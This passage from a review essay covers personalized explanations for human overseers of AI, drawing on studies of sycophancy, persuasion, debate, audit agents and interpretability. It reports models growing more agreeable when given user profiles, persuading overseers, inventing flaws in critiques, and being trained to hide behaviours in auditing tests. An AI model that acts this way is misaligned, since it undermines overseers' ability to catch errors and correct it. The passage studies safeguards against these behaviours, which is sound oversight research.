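These users were invented, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found something similar using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. They gave models a memory profile of each person, then asked for advice on personal conflicts. Overly agreeable answers increased by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, with no significant change in Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. In a separate test of two of the models, political explanations moved toward a person's views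 only when the model could infer those views.

The problem varies between models, which suggests that developers can reduce it, and newer models may do better. But no one in either study oversaw an AI, so the size of the effect on overseers is unknown. Findings about agreement on personal conflicts may not apply to medical scans, where the overseer's opinion has less to do with what the AI reports.

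### Four proposed safeguards

Tailoring an explanation's wording while keeping its evidence fixed isn't enough to prevent persuasion if the AI can still tell each overseer why that evidence should matter to someone like her. Rahman and colleagues tailored only the wording, and people's rankings still moved. A second AI, which didn't know who had received which version, judged that the conversations covered the evidence about equally well with and without tailored arguments. The difference was in which considerations the AI made feel important.

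A stricter rule would exclude any personal information that has no bearing on whether the output is right. It would exclude an overseer's income and values but allow what she knows about the subject, because that determines which terms and steps she needs explained. The code-review example in the section on knowledge follows this rule. There is some evidence that tailoring within limits like these can help without persuading. When Munduku and Negre ordered the same sentences to suit each reader, people understood more but were not detectably more likely to accept the recommendation. However, the researchers did not check whether people could spot a bad recommendation.

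Another proposal is for the AI under review to write one explanation without knowing who will read it, and for a second system to tailor it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, whose results support the first step, suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for factual correction. An AI that never sees a profile can't slant its answer to fit one. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support to the second step. It found that a model told to argue for a side shifted people's attitudes, while a model that only discussed the topic had no detectable effect. A system whose only job is to explain may therefore be less risky than one that defends its own answer.

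But the second system would still have the profile, and could also be sycophantic. It might drop a caveat it expects the overseer to dislike, or add a mistake she has no way to trace. It would also pass on anything misleading in the original. A cautious design would let it add background but not delete anything, and would keep the original one click away. None of these experiments tested this arrangement.

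Designers could also tell overseers that an explanation is tailored. This is easy, but there is little reason to expect it to protect them. The investors recognized the tailoring without being told, and it still influenced them. Rahman and colleagues cite three other experiments in which labels or warnings failed to remove an AI's influence, including one that told people a message had been tailored to their personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for political ads in three studies. Participants in Lin's experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

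A warning may still reduce the effect even if it doesn't eliminate it. Disclosure is probably more useful to auditors than to the overseers themselves. If the system records what each overseer saw and which personal details shaped it, an auditor can check whether overseers approve more wrong outputs when the explanation is tailored.

The last safeguard is to show the case against the output, which helped people reject wrong answers in Palod and colleagues' exam-question experiment. The investors could also read a written case against each company throughout the conversation, and the AI acknowledged strengths of the companies it ranked lower. However, the AI argued for only one side, answering questions and connecting its points to the investor's life. If designers tailor the case for an output, they should probably put the same effort into the case against it. Rahman and colleagues suggest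 showing an unpersonalized version alongside the personalized one and letting people remove the personal information used to tailor it, but they did not test either idea.

A team can test any of these safeguards by planting errors and giving some overseers explanations tailored to them, others explanations tailored to a colleague, and others the standard version. It should then compare how many right and how many wrong outputs each group accepts. If overseers normally accept 40% of wrong outputs, the team needs about 1,200 judgments of wrong outputs with each version to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point rise. With 50 overseers, that means 24 planted errors per person for each version, which is a lot of work but far less than measuring each overseer separately.

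## Do the results carry over to overseeing advanced AI?

A team can plant errors only in work that it knows how to check. Nearly all the experiments so far share this limit, because they used mazes, loan applications and exam questions, where researchers could score every answer. Most participants were students or paid volunteers who worked for an hour or two, with exceptions such as the 140 radiologists. But an overseer of advanced AI may have to judge several days of programming or research that nobody has time to repeat. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to using AI programmers, acknowledges that nearly all of its evidence about oversight predates AI agents that work on long tasks.

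### What changes when the overseer is a professional

Errors are probably much rarer at work than in experiments. Swaroop's AI recommended a weaker or wrong medicine 40% of the time, so participants had good reason to keep checking. Suppose an overseer catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, 80% of her flags are right, but if it is wrong once in a thousand outputs, fewer than 2% are. She would then learn that her suspicions are usually mistaken, and an explanation format that helped her for an hour might not keep her checking after a month.

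Professionals also miss many errors when they can't redo the work. The closest precedent may be peer review of scientific papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials in which researchers planted errors in papers. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors, and 68% missed that the results didn't support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors, and short training courses helped only modestly.

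People who notice an error may still not fix it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI that rated videos of teaching. They caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct outputs. But they revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they revised where it was right. An experiment that only asks people whether they agree with the AI would miss this problem.

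Practice can change which explanation works best. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, as the pool of raters became more skilled, search results and quoted evidence stopped making a detectable difference on the sentences where the AI was least confident. By then, showing raters the full display, with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no assistance. A team that chose its format based on the earlier results would soon have needed to retest it.

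Long shifts are another difference. Gaube and colleagues point out in their oversight framework that people are bad at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring. They also worry that relying on AI will erode the expertise overseers need to catch its mistakes. A one-hour experiment can't measure either effect.

### Critiques, audits and debates

Researchers who study the oversight of advanced AI often use a second AI to help the human judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critiques sometimes described flaws that didn't exist. It also cites work on four games that stand in for oversight, in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

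In the most realistic recent test, *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in a research paper that an AI had written about its own work, then gave eight people an hour to find them. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the AI's detailed records and an "audit agent", a second AI that could search those records and answer questions about them. People with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the others. With only four people per group, the size of this difference is very uncertain. The experiment also can't show how much of the difference came from the audit agent and how much from the records.

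Participants with the audit agent reported 33 problems, of which 14 matched planted errors. The other 19 could have been real flaws or false alarms. In one session, the agent claimed to have found a statistical error, then withdrew the claim when the participant pointed to a figure that contradicted it. An overseer who knew less about statistics might have reported a false problem.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) chose questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban (an invented language) that most people couldn't answer alone. They asked 192 people four questions each and let them discuss the answers with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model much weaker than current ones. The AI's original answer was right for three of the four questions. Half the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers.

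Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the AI's original answer. Reading both arguments did not significantly change the overall improvement. In an exploratory analysis, it did make people more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, which fits the results for two-sided arguments in Palod's exam-question experiment. People rejected the AI's original answer and chose the right one in 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of those 72, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participant may not have spotted the error.

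Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI had done better than either people or the AI alone. On factual questions, people did worse when they talked to the AI for more than one turn. Some of the earlier success may therefore have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the AI's answers to the rest. That strategy stops working once the AI knows everything the overseer does.

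In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single AI arguing for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

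This is encouraging, but the debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. By a rough calculation, the gap between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance. People who read a debate still chose the wrong answer about four times in ten.

None of these experiments tailored the explanation to its reader. Recchia and colleagues assigned the two-sided arguments at random. Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's beliefs but didn't tell the debaters about them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) personalized AI judges by having them imitate people with particular demographic profiles and beliefs about COVID-19. With debate, these AI judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges. That is a reason to consider AI judges, but it doesn't show that people judge better when a debate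 is tailored to them.

People who can question an AI get different explanations because they ask different questions. This lets an overseer adapt the explanation herself, without anyone guessing at her personality or expertise. But she may never hear about a problem she didn't think to ask about.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability outputs, which come from a model's internal workings, might help when an overseer can't trust what the model says about itself. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, asked eight machine-learning researchers and engineers to investigate mistakes by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their tool used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into components that people can label, such as "woman" or "stethoscope". Participants first saw which components had most influenced a classification.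 Then they could change a component's strength and run the model again:

new strength = original strength × (1 + m)

Setting m to −1 turns the component off, and setting it to 1 doubles it. If turning off the "woman" component changes the model's answer from "nurse" to "doctor", the participant has direct evidence that the component affected the answer. Without this step, the participant would know only that it seemed important.

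Seven of the eight participants found that writing in an image could mislead the model, and all eight found its gender bias. Everyone corrected both kinds of mistake, even those who hadn't identified the cause, so a successful correction doesn't prove understanding. Participants also warned that a fix for one image might not work on others and might cause new problems.

The task was much easier than real oversight because the tool showed the true label beside each image. Participants knew the model was wrong and had to work out why. The experiment also had no comparison group without the tool, so it can't show how much the tool helped.

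In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), five PhD students spent 30 minutes using a similar tool to explore a program that sorts news articles. They liked it, but asked to see whole articles instead of short extracts. They sometimes couldn't tell from an extract alone whether the program had made a mistake or the "correct" label was wrong. The study didn't measure how many errors the students caught.

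Neither study tailored the interpretability output to the person. Researchers now often leave people out of such tests. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a common method in which researchers train a model to hide a behavior, then measure how much a tool helps an AI auditor discover it. This is useful for comparing tools, but it can't show which display a human overseer would understand. It's also unclear whether the results apply to behavior that nobody deliberately trained into the model.

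### Explanations as part of a job

The framework by Gaube and colleagues treats explanation as one part of monitoring. The overseer has to have access to the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. Tailoring can help most with interpretation, for example by defining a term she doesn't know. It can't help if the system never recorded the information. She also needs the authority, skill and time to intervene once she finds a problem.

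Gaube and colleagues account for differences between overseers by including their abilities, authority, responsibilities and goals in a template that organizations can use to plan oversight. But these are mostly facts about the job and qualifications, so they support adjusting explanations to role and knowledge more than to personality. Gaube and colleagues also warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. An overseer who has 20 seconds per case will probably miss errors regardless of how the explanation is formatted.

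*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that qualified experts should test an AI's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of relying on explanations produced after the output. It also calls for systems that suit particular communities of users, which again means tailoring to groups. The proposal works best where outcomes are known soon enough to learn from.

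*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops on what overseers want. The 12 participants, who had experience of grading in psychology or computer science, had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers. Most started regrading everything themselves, which they found slow and frustrating. The participants then designed their own interfaces.

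Participants wanted to understand their role, understand the AI, do something meaningful, and have contact with other people. Faas and colleagues turned these needs into twelve points for designers to consider, including how freely overseers should be able to choose their own methods. Some participants wanted to start with the answers where the AI was least confident, and others with students who had narrowly failed. One group pointed out that people differ in how much social contact they want at work, including with the AI.

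These are good reasons to let overseers arrange some of their work. But the workshops didn't measure whether the new designs helped anyone catch errors. Participants also considered choosing to check the answers that were easiest or most fun to grade, and if everyone on a team did that, nobody would check the dull ones.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organizations using them can interpret and use the outputs properly. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for problems, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it.

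Neither article requires or forbids personalized explanations. A provider could give a beginner more background than an expert, but a provider that hid a system's known limits from some overseers would have trouble showing that those overseers could understand those limits.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these rules from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to no later than December 2027 and the second to no later than August 2028. These dates may have changed since, and the current legal text has the ones that apply.

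Article 14 also covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses.

### When two reviewers miss the same error

A second reviewer helps only if she catches errors that the first one misses. If each reviewer misses a share m of errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

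share of errors that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

The table assumes that each reviewer misses 20% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs, with the same correlation for both kinds of mistake. The team investigates anything either reviewer flags.

| Correlation | Errors that both miss | Correct outputs that at least one flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
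| 1 | 20% | 10% |

Two reviewers who read the same misleading explanation will probably make many of the same mistakes. Showing them different explanations might make their mistakes less correlated, but cause more false alarms. This could be worthwhile even if one of the explanations were slightly worse. If the correlation fell from 0.5 to 0.2, each reviewer's miss rate could rise from 20% to about 28% without the team missing more errors.

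None of these studies tested this directly, but there is evidence that different reviewers notice different things. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so checking the combined list might take a lot of work. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) found that AI and human reviewers mostly caught different problems. The AI was better at spotting technical mistakes, while people were better at interpreting statistics and judging whether an analysis made sense in its field.

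In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all places where he had deleted information from a paper. If the AI under review leaves something out of its explanation, rewriting the explanation to suit each overseer won't put it back. At least one reviewer should work from the original evidence.

A second opinion still has some value when everyone sees the same display. When Jain and colleagues gave raters the same kind of evidence, individuals were right 75.1% of the time on the hardest sentences, and the majority was right 84.5% of the time. By a rough calculation, five equally accurate raters whose mistakes were independent would have reached about 90%. The shortfall suggests raters tended to get the same sentences wrong.

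How reviewers combine their judgments also affects accuracy. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, voting after a debate raised group accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, but people were no more accurate after discussing the debate with one another (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Among AI judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, but it didn't help panels made up of copies of one model. A team should therefore record each reviewer's judgment before anyone discusses the case.

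Personalization makes reviewers harder to compare. If Ana always gets diagrams and Ben always gets text, and Ana misses more errors, an auditor can't tell whether the cause is Ana or the diagrams. A team can avoid this by rotating the formats, so that the two reviewers of each case see different explanations and everyone uses every format over time. Rotation requires no information about anyone's personality, and the team could use the records to check whether any reviewer does better with one format.

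Two reviewers can also become careless because each expects the other to check. Gaube and colleagues found this risk with two official overseers when they applied their template to AI-assisted hiring. Different explanations could make it worse if Ana assumes that Ben's contains a warning that hers lacks. Any warning that could change the decision should therefore appear in both explanations.
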